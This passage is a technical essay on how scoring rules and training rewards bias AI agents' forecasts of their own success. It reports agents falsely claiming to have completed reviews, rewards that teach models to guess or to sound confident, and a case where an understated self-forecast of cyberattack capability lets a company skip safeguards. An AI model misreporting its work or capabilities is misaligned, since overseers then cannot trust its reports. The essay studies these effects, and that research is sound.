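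Zellner wanted economists to stop treating biased forecasts as proof that forecasters are irrational. A survey by Zarnowitz had found that almost all professional forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated real growth. Zellner replied that economists could not tell from those errors alone whether the forecasters had judged poorly, faced an unusual period, or sensibly guarded against the more harmful kind of error.

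The share of a real job that an agent completes may not be smoothly distributed. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of finishing all ten subtasks and otherwise finishes exactly five. The 20th percentile is then 50% and the 80th is 100%. As a developer raises the penalty for overclaiming, the best forecast stays at 100% until that penalty is 1.5 times the penalty for underclaiming, then drops abruptly to 50%, just as a yes-or-no forecast would switch from one answer to the other.

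A penalty can be lopsided even when it looks symmetric. Businesses often score forecasts by absolute percentage error, which is the size of the error divided by the actual result. In the same job, the agent has a 60% chance of finishing everything and a 40% chance of finishing half. If it forecasts 100% and finishes half, the error is 50/50, or 100%, so the average error for that forecast is 40%. If it forecasts 50% and finishes everything, the error is 50/100, or 50%, so the average is 30%. The lower forecast scores better on this measure, although the higher one has a smaller average absolute error, at 20 points rather than 30.

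In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price to show that some penalties can rank uninformed forecasters above an informed one. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the price forecast its mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The pessimist beat the statistician on absolute percentage error and, narrowly, on absolute error. The optimist won when the error was a percentage of the forecast rather than of the actual price. Gneiting concluded that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either announce the penalty in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and use a penalty suited to it.

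### A probability

When an agent forecasts its chance of fixing a single bug, any forecast below 100% was too low if it succeeds, and any forecast above 0% was too high if it fails. A developer who wants to penalize overclaiming more heavily than underclaiming can therefore use outcome weighting, which multiplies the forecast penalty by a larger factor when the agent fails.

Let *w*₁ be the factor for successes and *w*₀ the factor for failures. An agent with a true chance *p* that reports *q* has an expected Brier penalty of

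*w*₁*p*(1 − *q*)² + *w*₀(1 − *p*)*q*².

At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero, which requires *w*₁*p*(1 − *q*) = *w*₀(1 − *p*)*q*. Solving for the report gives

*q* = *w*₁*p* / (*w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*)).

The log score, another common proper rule, sets the penalty to the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected weighted penalty is lowest when *w*₁*p*/*q* = *w*₀(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which rearranges to the same formula. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove that the formula holds for every smooth, strictly proper score, so choosing the Brier score over the log score does not prevent the bias.

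If training weights failures four times as heavily as successes, the best report for the agent with a 60% chance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 27%. If it weights successes four times as heavily as failures, the best report is 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.4), or 86%. The 27% comes from counting each failure four times. Out of 100 such bugs, the agent fixes 60 and fails on 40, which counts as 60 successes and 160 failures, and 60 out of 220 is 27%.

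Medical statisticians have seen this effect in risk models for rare diseases, which developers often train on data adjusted to make sick and healthy patients equally common. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found that such adjustments made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome, without improving their AUROC. They warn that doctors using such a model might refer patients for surgery too readily.

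The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = (*w*₁ / *w*₀) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

so a 4:1 penalty on overclaiming divides the odds by four. Odds of 1.5 (a 60% chance) become 0.375 (27%). The log-odds fall by log 4, or about 1.39, whatever the agent's true chance. In percentage points the shift varies a lot.

| True chance of success | Best report, failures weighted 4:1 | Best report, successes weighted 4:1 |
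|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% |
| 40% | 14% | 73% |
| 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When failures are weighted four times as heavily as successes, the best reports for the easier and harder bugs from earlier are 50% and 14%, although the agent's chances of success are 80% and 40%. The reports average 32% against a success rate of 60%, so the agent looks underconfident by 28 percentage points. Its ordinary Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.28, but its AUROC stays at 0.71.

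With a 4:1 weighting, the report reaches 50% when the true chance of success is 80%, which is also where the best yes-or-no answer changes. Because the forecast already reflects the greater harm of failure, a developer can count that harm twice. This happens if the developer treats a failed job as four times as bad as a missed opportunity and so delegates only bugs with a forecast above 80%. A report of 80% corresponds to a true chance of 94%, so the developer will turn down many bugs worth delegating. Elkan recommends learning the probabilities from unadjusted data and applying the error weights only when making the decision.

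The same problem arises when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) presents Gneiting and Ranjan's general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. To get the best expected score, a forecaster would have to multiply each outcome's true probability by its weight, then rescale the results to add up to one.

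Judging forecasts only after something has gone wrong is an extreme form of unequal penalty. In the formula, this sets *w*₁ to zero, so the best report is 0% for any task the agent might fail. In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared the best possible forecasts with deliberately bad ones that were always 2.5 units higher. The bad forecasts had about four times the average absolute error, 2.51 against 0.64. But on the highest 5% of outcomes they looked better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. They also describe a real case in which Italian scientists were convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted. A developer who reviews an agent's forecasts only after failed jobs gives it the same incentive to predict failure every time.

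### Penalties that push a probability to 0% or 100%

Buja and colleagues show that absolute error, a penalty equal to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, always favours a report of 100% when success is likelier than failure and 0% when it is less likely. A developer might still choose this penalty because it seems simpler. If an agent has a 60% chance of success and forecasts a probability *q*, its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*, which equals 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This falls as *q* rises, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 100%.

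Penalizing overclaiming four times as heavily changes the expected penalty to 0.6(1 − *q*) + 1.6*q*, or 0.6 + *q*. This rises with *q*, so the best report is 0%. If underclaiming is penalized four times as heavily instead, the best report is 100%. The best report switches from 0% to 100% at a true chance of 80% in the first case and 20% in the second, the same thresholds as for a yes or no forecast. Although the developer asked for a probability, the penalty favors reporting 0% or 100%, which amounts to a yes or no.

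Raising the error to some other power doesn't solve this, since Buja and colleagues show that squared error is the only proper score of that kind. If the power is 1.5, the best report for a 60% chance is 69%, and if it is 3, the best report is 55%. These penalties make forecasts too extreme or too cautious, but they treat both directions of error equally, so they don't systematically favour high or low answers.

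### How certainty removes the bias

All of these biases vanish when the agent knows what will happen, because the true answer then incurs no penalty. Under any of the weightings above, an agent should report 0% if it has no chance of fixing a bug and 100% if it is certain to fix it. Likewise, a forecast of an amount should equal the mean when the standard deviation is zero. When failures are weighted 4:1, the shift is largest at a true chance of 67%, which the agent should report as 33%.

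A better-informed agent will therefore look less biased, even under the same penalty. If an agent can't tell the easier bugs from the harder ones, it has to assume a 60% chance of fixing each of the 100. Its best report under the 4:1 weighting is then 27% each time, which is 33 points too low. An agent that can tell them apart is 28 points too low on average, and one that knew exactly which bugs it would fix would show no bias. If one model underclaims less than another, it may be because it knows more, not because its developer set milder penalties.

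The bias also distorts how a forecast changes during the work. Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of success and then gets most of its tests to pass, which raises its true chance to 95%. Its best report under the 4:1 weighting rises from 27% to 83%, a gain of 56 points instead of 35. If the work goes badly and the true chance drops to 20%, the best report falls by only 21 points instead of 40. The agent applies the same shift in log-odds throughout, but an observer might think it overreacts to good news and underreacts to bad news.

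Certainty also matters for completion claims. If the grader checks the record, an agent that knows it skipped a file gains nothing by claiming to have read it, however heavily the grader penalizes underclaiming. Unequal penalties alone therefore can't explain the false claims of complete reviews that Smyth and colleagues recorded. Either the agents were unsure what they had read, or training had rewarded false claims because graders didn't check.

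### Which answers can be converted back

If the developer knows the weights, a weighted probability can be turned back into the true one by reversing the shift in the odds:

*p* = *w*₀*q* / (*w*₀*q* + *w*₁(1 − *q*)).

Under the 4:1 weighting, a report of 27% converts back to 60%. Estimating unknown weights from past forecasts is a harder problem.

Caplin and colleagues tested the conversion on neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed the disease. They weighted positive cases 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as negative ones. At the highest weighting, the formula turns a 1% chance of pneumonia into a score of 50%. The networks' scores followed the formula closely at all three weightings, and when converted back into probabilities, they matched the actual rates of pneumonia. They averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image, which they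 think helped, so a single network's scores might not convert as accurately.

With far larger weights, the conversion can fail. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, trained a model to predict which of 24 products each customer of the bank Santander would add next, with weights that ranged from 78 to more than 8 million. The weighting ruined the model's ranking of products, and converting the scores back recovered only 5% of the lost ranking quality. About a sixth of the scores had risen so high that the computer stored them as exactly 1, so no conversion could separate them. Goto then limited how far each training step could move the scores, so that none reached 1. With the loosest limit, conversion raised the ranking score from 0.718 to 0.806, almost level with the unweighted model's 0.808. With tighter limits, the model learned only part of the shift, so the conversion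 overcorrected.

Rounding and incomplete training could both make it hard to recover a language model's chance of success from its report. Models usually report whole percentages, so very unequal weights would lead them to give the same number for different chances. If failures counted 100 times as much as successes, an agent with a 60% chance should report 1.5%. Rounding that to 1% would convert back to 50%, and rounding it to 2% would convert back to 67%. Incomplete training could be a bigger problem. If the 4:1 weighting had moved the agent's report only from 60% to 40% by the time training stopped, the standard conversion would turn 40% into 73%, which overstates the agent's chance.

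A forecast of an amount is harder to convert, because the bias depends on the agent's uncertainty. Under the 4:1 linear penalty, a forecast of 43% could come from an agent that expects to finish 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, or from one that expects 52% with a standard deviation of 10, so the developer would need to ask for the standard deviation too. Granger (1999) concluded in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasters should generally provide the whole distribution, since the mean is the best forecast only under a limited range of costs. For a single bug, the probability of success is the whole distribution, so a developer who has the true 60% can work out the best decision for any pair of costs.

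The agent's chance of success can't be recovered from a yes or no, or from a report that the penalty has pushed to 0% or 100%. At 4:1, agents with a 10%, 60% or 75% chance of success should all say no, and under absolute error they should all report 0%. Past results would show the developer how often the agent fixes a bug after saying no, but not which of those bugs it had a good chance of fixing. Asking again under different penalties recovers some of this information. If the agent says no at 4:1 and yes at 1:4, and both answers are the best ones given its information, its chance of success is between 20% and 80%.

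## Can a penalty be unequal and still reward the true probability?

A developer can penalize overclaiming more than underclaiming without moving the best forecast, unlike outcome weighting, which moves it by counting every failure several times. Suppose an agent that states a chance *c* of success earns *c* if it succeeds and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) if it fails, where ln is the natural logarithm. A report of 60% then earns 0.60 after a success and −0.32 after a failure, and a report of 90% earns 0.90 or −1.40. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this rule the Brier-log hybrid and credit it to earlier work by Wu and colleagues.

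If the agent's true chance is *p*, its expected reward is

*c* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*).

The slope of this curve is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*), which is positive while the report *c* is below the true probability *p*, zero at *p* and negative above it. The true probability is therefore the only best report, and the rule is strictly proper. An agent with a 60% chance of success has an expected score of 0.233 if it reports 60%. Reporting 80% lowers that score by 0.077, and reporting 40% lowers it by 0.038. Overclaiming by 20 points thus loses about twice as much as underclaiming by 20 points, but the agent still does best by reporting 60%.

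This works because the expected gains and losses balance at the true probability. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, raising its report by one point from 60% adds 0.010 to the reward for success and subtracts 0.015 from the reward for failure. These changes cancel on average because the agent succeeds 1.5 times as often as it fails. Tan and colleagues prove a version of an older result that every smooth proper rule must keep this balance at every level. At a report of *c*, the extra loss after a failure must be *c*/(1 − *c*) times the extra gain after a success, which is four times at 80% and nine times at 90%. Outcome weighting breaks the balance because it multiplies only the gain or only the loss.

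A proper rule can still put more at stake at some reported probabilities than at others, as long as the stakes for success and failure scale together. In the hybrid, the stakes rise with the report. For an agent with a 60% chance of success, moving its report from 80% to 81% reduces its expected score by about 0.010, while moving it from 40% to 39% reduces it by only about 0.003.

Some familiar proper rules, such as the log score, are also unequal. Under the log score, an agent with a 60% chance of success loses an average of 0.105 by reporting 80% instead of 60%, but 0.081 by reporting 40%. When failure is more likely than success, the log score penalizes underestimates more, so at a true chance of 40%, reporting 20% loses more than reporting 60%. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally.

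### Proper rules as sums of yes-or-no decisions

Buja and colleagues show that every proper rule is a weighted mixture of yes-or-no decision penalties that differ in how heavily they weigh false positives against false negatives. They credit the most general form of this result to Schervish (1989).

The agent's penalty can be understood as the sum of losses across many imagined developers who all receive its forecast for the same bug. A developer with a threshold *t* delegates the bug if the forecast is above *t*. The developer loses *t* if they delegate and the agent fails, and 1 − *t* if they don't delegate a bug the agent would have fixed. A developer with a threshold of 80% therefore loses four times as much from a failed job as from a missed success.

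If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% leads every developer to the decision with the lowest expected loss. A forecast of 80% affects only developers with thresholds between 60% and 80%, who delegate a bug they should have kept. A forecast of 40% affects only those with thresholds between 40% and 60%, who keep a bug they should have delegated. Nobody gains in either case, so 60% is the best forecast whatever the mix of developers. The mix determines only which errors are penalized more heavily.

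The Brier score corresponds to equal numbers of developers at every threshold. The log score puts most of them near 0% and 100%, so it relies heavily on extreme probability estimates, as Buja and colleagues note. The hybrid puts five times as many at 90% as at 50%, which is why it penalizes overclaiming more than underclaiming. Buja and colleagues also give an example designed for a threshold of 25%, where a missed success is three times as bad as a failed job. Under that rule, an agent with a 60% chance of success loses nearly four times as much by reporting 40% as by reporting 80%.

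Tan and colleagues derive the same kind of rule from a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so an agent gains on average by answering when its chance of being right is above *t*. The hybrid is the agent's average result over quizzes with every *t* from 0 to 1, if it answers whenever its report is above *t*. An agent that has a 60% chance of being right but reports 80% has to answer in quizzes it should skip. In the worst of them, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so its expected result is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. If it reports 40% instead, it skips quizzes it should answer, but it would have gained at most a third of a point on average in any of them.

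Statisticians have also used the word "asymmetric" for a different property of proper rules. Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the rules then in use gave perfectly calibrated forecasters their worst expected score at a probability of one-half. An agent that fixes 10% of its bugs and always predicts 10% has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that fixes 60% and always predicts 60% has a score of 0.24. Neither can tell which bugs it will fix, so the first agent's better score doesn't reflect greater skill. Winkler developed asymmetric proper rules, which can place the worst expected score at a different probability, to make scores more comparable between situations, and applied one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. These rules are useful for comparing agents on tasks of different difficulty, but Winkler didn't design them to discourage overclaiming.

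### An experiment with eight reward schemes

Tan and colleagues tested whether the shape of a reward scheme affects the bias of the trained model. They ordered eight schemes from the one they expected to produce the most overconfident models to the one they expected to produce the least overconfident. The first, Correctness-only, gives 1 point for a right answer and ignores the stated confidence. Three schemes named Overconfidence penalize underclaiming more than overclaiming. Brier-1, which adds a point for a right answer to the Brier score, penalizes both equally. Two schemes named Underconfidence, along with the Brier-log hybrid, penalize overclaiming more. In theory, none of the eight lets a model gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

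The researchers used each scheme for reinforcement learning on small language models. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on four datasets: BigMath and DeepMath-103K, which contain mathematics problems; HotpotQA, which contains questions about a set of sources; and a modified HotpotQA with two sources removed from each question, sometimes ones needed to answer it. They trained Qwen 3 (4B) on two of these datasets and Gemma 4 (E2B) on one. The models worked out an answer before stating their confidence in it, so the results may not apply to predictions made before a model attempts the question.

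The second column of the table shows how much expected reward a model with a 60% chance of success loses by reporting 80% or 40%, calculated from the schemes' formulas. The other columns show the measured overconfidence in percentage points.

| Reward scheme | Lost by reporting 80% / 40% | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
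| Before reinforcement learning | – | +70 | +53 | +43 | +46 |
| Correctness-only | 0 / 0 | +32 | +55 | +38 | +59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 / 0.007 | +18 | +23 | +33 | +39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 / 0.028 | +4 | +1 | +21 | +9 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.030 / 0.035 | +2 | +12 | +14 | +9 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 / 0.040 | +2 | +6 | +15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.052 / 0.043 | +2 | +8 | +14 | +9 |
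| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 / 0.043 | −4 | +6 | +16 | +2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 / 0.038 | +1 | +5 | +18 | +2 |

Overconfidence tends to fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as Tan and colleagues predicted. Qwen 2.5 showed the same trend on the other two datasets. Its overconfidence fell from 57 points with Correctness-only to −3 with the hybrid on DeepMath-103K, and from 33 to 11 on HotpotQA.

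The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K. It was overconfident by 35 points under Underconfidence-1 and by 10 under Overconfidence-1000, the reverse of the predicted order. Tan and colleagues blame badly formatted output, which made up more than half of the model's responses under three of the schemes, including Underconfidence-1. They suspect many responses ran too long and were cut off. A model whose predictions don't account for such failures will look overconfident under any reward scheme.

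Most of the trend comes from the schemes at the overconfident end, which differ from the others in strength as well as direction. Correctness-only doesn't penalize misstated confidence at all. Under Overconfidence-1000, a model with a 60% chance of success that states the highest confidence allowed loses only 0.015, compared with 0.16 under Brier-1 and 1.36 under the hybrid. The models started out very overconfident, so a weak penalty may have failed to change them. On BigMath, Correctness-only raised Qwen 2.5's average confidence from 95% to 99%, and its overconfidence fell only because its accuracy rose from 25% to 67%.

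Comparing Brier-1 with the hybrid is a better test of whether unequal penalties shift confidence in a particular direction, because both penalize misstated confidence substantially but only the hybrid penalizes overclaiming more. Qwen 2.5 was 1.5 to 1.9 points less overconfident under the hybrid on all four datasets. On modified HotpotQA, however, overconfidence was about 3 points higher under the hybrid for Qwen 3 and 8 points higher for Gemma 4. Tan and colleagues report a single result for each combination, so differences of this size could be chance variation between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that a model stays overconfident when its reward hardly depends on its stated confidence, but much weaker evidence that an unequal proper rule biases a model towards the error with the smaller penalty.

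A cleaner test would compare the hybrid with its mirror image, a rule that penalizes underclaiming as heavily as the hybrid penalizes overclaiming.

### Why a bias can remain when the best report is unbiased

Even under a proper rule, a model may fail to find the true probability, and some wrong reports cost less than others.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, study unequal penalties in forecasts of whole distributions, such as the number of Covid-19 deaths in a US state next week. For a normal distribution, the log score penalizes a forecast with half the correct variance more than one with double the correct variance. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), another popular proper score, penalizes the forecast with double the variance more. Among ten leading teams in the US Covid-19 Forecast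 Hub, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under the CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues also prove that a forecaster who expects conditions to change, but doesn't know in which direction, can often improve the expected score by making the forecast wider or narrower than past data support.

Success forecasts could become biased in a similar way, because a language model may state different numbers when asked the same question twice. The following calculation is an illustration rather than a finding from any of these papers. Suppose an agent with a 60% chance aims for some central value *m*, but its reports land 20 points above or below it, equally often. Under the hybrid, its expected reward is

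*m* + 0.2 ln((1 − *m*)² − 0.04),

which is highest when *m* is about 0.52. If the agent aimed for 60%, half its reports would be 80%, and the hybrid makes those expensive. Aiming for 52% makes its reports 72% and 32%, which are eight points too low on average but earn more. Under the Brier score, the best centre stays at 60%, and under Overconfidence-4 it rises to 64%.

The bias shrinks quickly as the reports become more consistent. If they fall only 10 points above or below the centre, the best centre under the hybrid is almost 58%. Making the reports consistent also raises the reward more than biasing them does. With a scatter of 20 points, moving the centre from 60% to 52% raises the expected reward from 0.176 to 0.188, while reporting 60% every time would raise it to 0.233. A developer who averaged many of the trained agent's answers would remove the scatter but still get 52%.

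A model that is unsure of its true probability gains by leaning towards the error with the smaller penalty only if its reports contain errors it can't correct, such as random variation in the number it writes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty itself creates an incentive to lean, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. If a model thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, its overall chance is 60%, and 60% is its best report under any strictly proper rule.

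Training can also stop before a model learns to give the best-scoring report. The remaining bias then depends on where the model started, and can even be in the opposite direction from the one the penalty encourages. Qwen 3 was still overconfident by 18 points on modified HotpotQA after training with the hybrid, the scheme that penalized overclaiming most.

### Should overclaiming cost more?

People act on what an agent says it can do. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of moving a customer database safely when the true chance is 50%, a developer may let it try without making a backup, and the company could lose its data. A forecast that is too low often does less damage, because a person does the work instead. Penalizing overclaiming more heavily than underclaiming in training therefore seems sensible.

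The standard reply is Elkan's advice to keep costs out of the forecast and apply them only when making the decision. Suppose three developers will delegate a bug to an agent only if its chance of success is at least 20%, 50% and 80% respectively. If the agent reports its true chance of 60%, the first two delegate, the third declines, and all three choose correctly. If a 4:1 outcome weighting lowers the report to 27%, the second developer wrongly declines. The third, whom the heavier penalty was meant to protect, still declines. A lower report would help the third developer only if the agent had been overclaiming, and then it would be better to make its forecasts accurate.

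The consequences of an error also differ between tasks. The same developer might accept a 30% chance of success for a first draft of a report but insist on 99% for a change to a payment system. The people training the agent can't know all these consequences in advance, and no single adjustment to the forecast would suit every task. This is an argument against penalties that move the best report away from the true probability, such as outcome weighting, but not against an unequal proper rule, under which the best report is still 60%.

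Keeping the harm of each kind of error out of the forecast is harder when users see only words. An agent may write "this should fix the bug" without giving a number, so readers can't apply their own thresholds. Someone has to decide how likely success must be before the agent writes that sentence. If false reassurance does four times as much harm as a needless warning, the agent should write it only when the chance of success is above 80%. Weighting the two errors unequally is appropriate here because choosing the words is a yes-or-no decision. But the agent can still base that decision on an unbiased probability and give the number to anyone who asks. A hospital could then require a higher threshold than a games company without retraining the model.

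Another objection is that a model with limited information or training may be unable to forecast accurately at every level, so its developer must choose where accuracy matters most. Suppose an agent sees three equally common kinds of bug and fixes 20%, 60% and 90% of them, but can give only two different forecasts. Under the Brier score, it does best to group the 60% and 90% kinds together and report 20% and 75%. Under the hybrid, it does best to group the 20% and 60% kinds and report 40% and 90%. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but they suit different users. A developer with a threshold of 80% needs the second set to identify the bugs worth delegating. A developer with a threshold of 30% needs the first, because the second would lead them to delegate bugs the agent fixes only 20% of the time.

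Buja and colleagues recommend this kind of tailoring, in which the rule gives most weight to probabilities near the threshold that matters. They expect it to help most with simple models that can't fit the probabilities well, and less with flexible ones. It isn't clear which group a language model forecasting its own success belongs to, but the BigMath results suggest that Qwen 2.5 faced a similar trade-off. Compared with Brier-1, Underconfidence-4 reduced its overconfidence on the hardest third of the problems from 19 points to 11, but raised its underconfidence from 9 points to 12 on the easiest third and from 3 to 11 on the middle third. The hybrid shifted the errors much less, so this trade-off doesn't simply grow with the penalty for overclaiming.

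Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm underclaiming does, which is easy to overlook because a task nobody delegates never visibly fails. An agent with a 60% chance of success would make money on the $1 coding contracts described earlier, but if it reports 27%, a developer who trusts that number will decline them all. Barkan and colleagues' results suggest that agents choosing their own contracts could be just as cautious.

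A scheme that penalizes overclaiming heavily may also make a model less accurate at the task itself. Qwen 2.5 answered 41% of the DeepMath-103K test problems correctly after training with Brier-1, but only 26% after training with the hybrid. Its average confidence was within three percentage points of its accuracy in both cases, so a developer who checked only for overconfidence would have missed the decline. On BigMath, the two schemes produced the same accuracy, 67%.

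Underclaiming can be the more dangerous error when a model forecasts whether it could do something harmful. Suppose a company adds safeguards if its model has more than a 10% chance of completing a certain kind of cyberattack, and it relies partly on the model's own forecast. If the true chance is 20%, the company should add them. But if the model was trained with a 4:1 outcome weighting that favors caution, the forecast that scores best is about 6%, and the company may decide not to add them.

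## Which errors do ordinary training rewards punish?

The calculations so far used penalties of known size. In ordinary training, developers may never choose a ratio between the penalties. They reward models for passing tests, for giving answers that people prefer and for reporting their work honestly, and any of these rewards can penalize errors in one direction less than errors in the other. The training algorithm can also distort a reward that penalizes both directions equally.

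### Right-or-wrong grading

The simplest reward gives 1 point if the agent's patch passes hidden tests and nothing if it doesn't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that grading this way teaches language models to guess. If the coding agent has only a 5% chance of fixing a bug, submitting a patch earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting that it can't find the cause earns nothing. More generally, they prove that if a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The argument first appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

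GRPO trains the agent to follow this incentive. Suppose the agent attempts the bug eight times. It submits a patch in four attempts and admits failure in the other four, and one patch passes. The average reward is 1/8, so the successful attempt is 7/8 above average and each of the others is 1/8 below. GRPO therefore penalizes each failed patch exactly as much as each honest admission. But the four patches together gain 1/2, because one of them passed, while the four admissions together lose 1/2. An admission can never score above average, because its reward is always zero. If no patch had passed, all eight attempts would have scored zero and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

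Benchmarks add to the pressure, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade chats out of 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair one with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" can therefore score below a confident mistake. SWE-bench, the source of many of the coding tasks described earlier, scores a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same.

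A test of two OpenAI models shows how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues gave the models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, first as written and then with an instruction that there was no penalty for guessing.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
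| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy when both models are told to guess. It had left more questions unanswered because of a different policy about when to answer, not because it had less knowledge.

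The researchers also tested a way of reducing errors on four newer models. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also cut correct ones from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore reject the change for all four models, even though it improved every model's score when a point was subtracted for each wrong answer.

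Guessing starts earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to sort statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate at this sorting, which is high when statements are hard to sort, as with the birthdays of obscure people. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Next-word training minimizes the log score, which is a proper scoring rule, so these errors arise without any asymmetric penalty.

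The argument has less bearing on self-forecasts than it may seem to, because it concerns whether to answer. A right-or-wrong reward ignores any probability the agent states, so the agent could submit a patch for every bug and still say truthfully that this one has a 5% chance of working. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that gets everything wrong but gives every answer 0% confidence. A right-or-wrong reward penalizes neither overclaiming nor underclaiming in a forecast. It would favour higher forecasts only if stating a higher number made the agent more likely to succeed, perhaps by making it persist. Otherwise it leaves forecasts roughly where they started, which for current models is usually too high.

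Kalai and colleagues also ran their experiments on finished models, without training any under different grading. The experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much of the overclaiming in today's models comes from those scores. The grading rule can't be the only problem, because even when the prompt set terms equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four newer models answered so often that they would have scored better by never answering.

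### Answers that people prefer

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident responses regardless of whether they are correct. This is plausible because someone comparing two patches may not have time to run either, and "this fixes the bug" is more reassuring than "this probably fixes the bug". Using a language model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

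A slight preference among raters for confident answers could have a large effect. Suppose raters pick the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A typical reward model represents this as a score gap equal to the log-odds of the preference, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then favours the confident wording in every answer, not just in 60% of them, unless something else in the training opposes it.

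If the developer also scores forecasts with a proper rule, the two rewards pull against each other. Suppose the agent receives the negative of its Brier score plus a bonus for confidence of 0.2 times the stated probability *q*. With a true chance *p*, its expected reward is

−*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² + 0.2*q*,

which is highest when *q* = *p* + 0.1. The agent should report 70% when its chance is 60%, and 50% when its chance is 40%. Unlike outcome weighting, the bonus also biases the agent when it knows what will happen. A bug it has no chance of fixing gets a forecast of 10%.

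People who say that training rewards confidence often mean this uniform upward bias. To measure it, a researcher could use a reward model to score the same answer in more and less confident wording, then check whether training on those scores raises a model's forecasts relative to its success rate. The second step is needed because a model can learn to sound more confident while still giving the same forecast when asked.

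### How GRPO can make forecasts too extreme

Training can fail to reward the true probability even when it scores forecasts with a proper rule and adds no bonus. The standard form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to put all groups on the same scale. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%.

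For example, suppose a bug has a 60% chance of being fixed, and the model makes a group of four forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The developer scores all four against the same outcome, using the negative of the Brier score as the reward. The second and third columns show how far each reward is above or below the group's average. The last two columns show the average push each forecast receives, given that success happens 60% of the time.

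| Forecast | If the bug is fixed | If it isn't | Average push without dividing | Average push after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 | −0.37 |
| 60% | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 | +0.16 |

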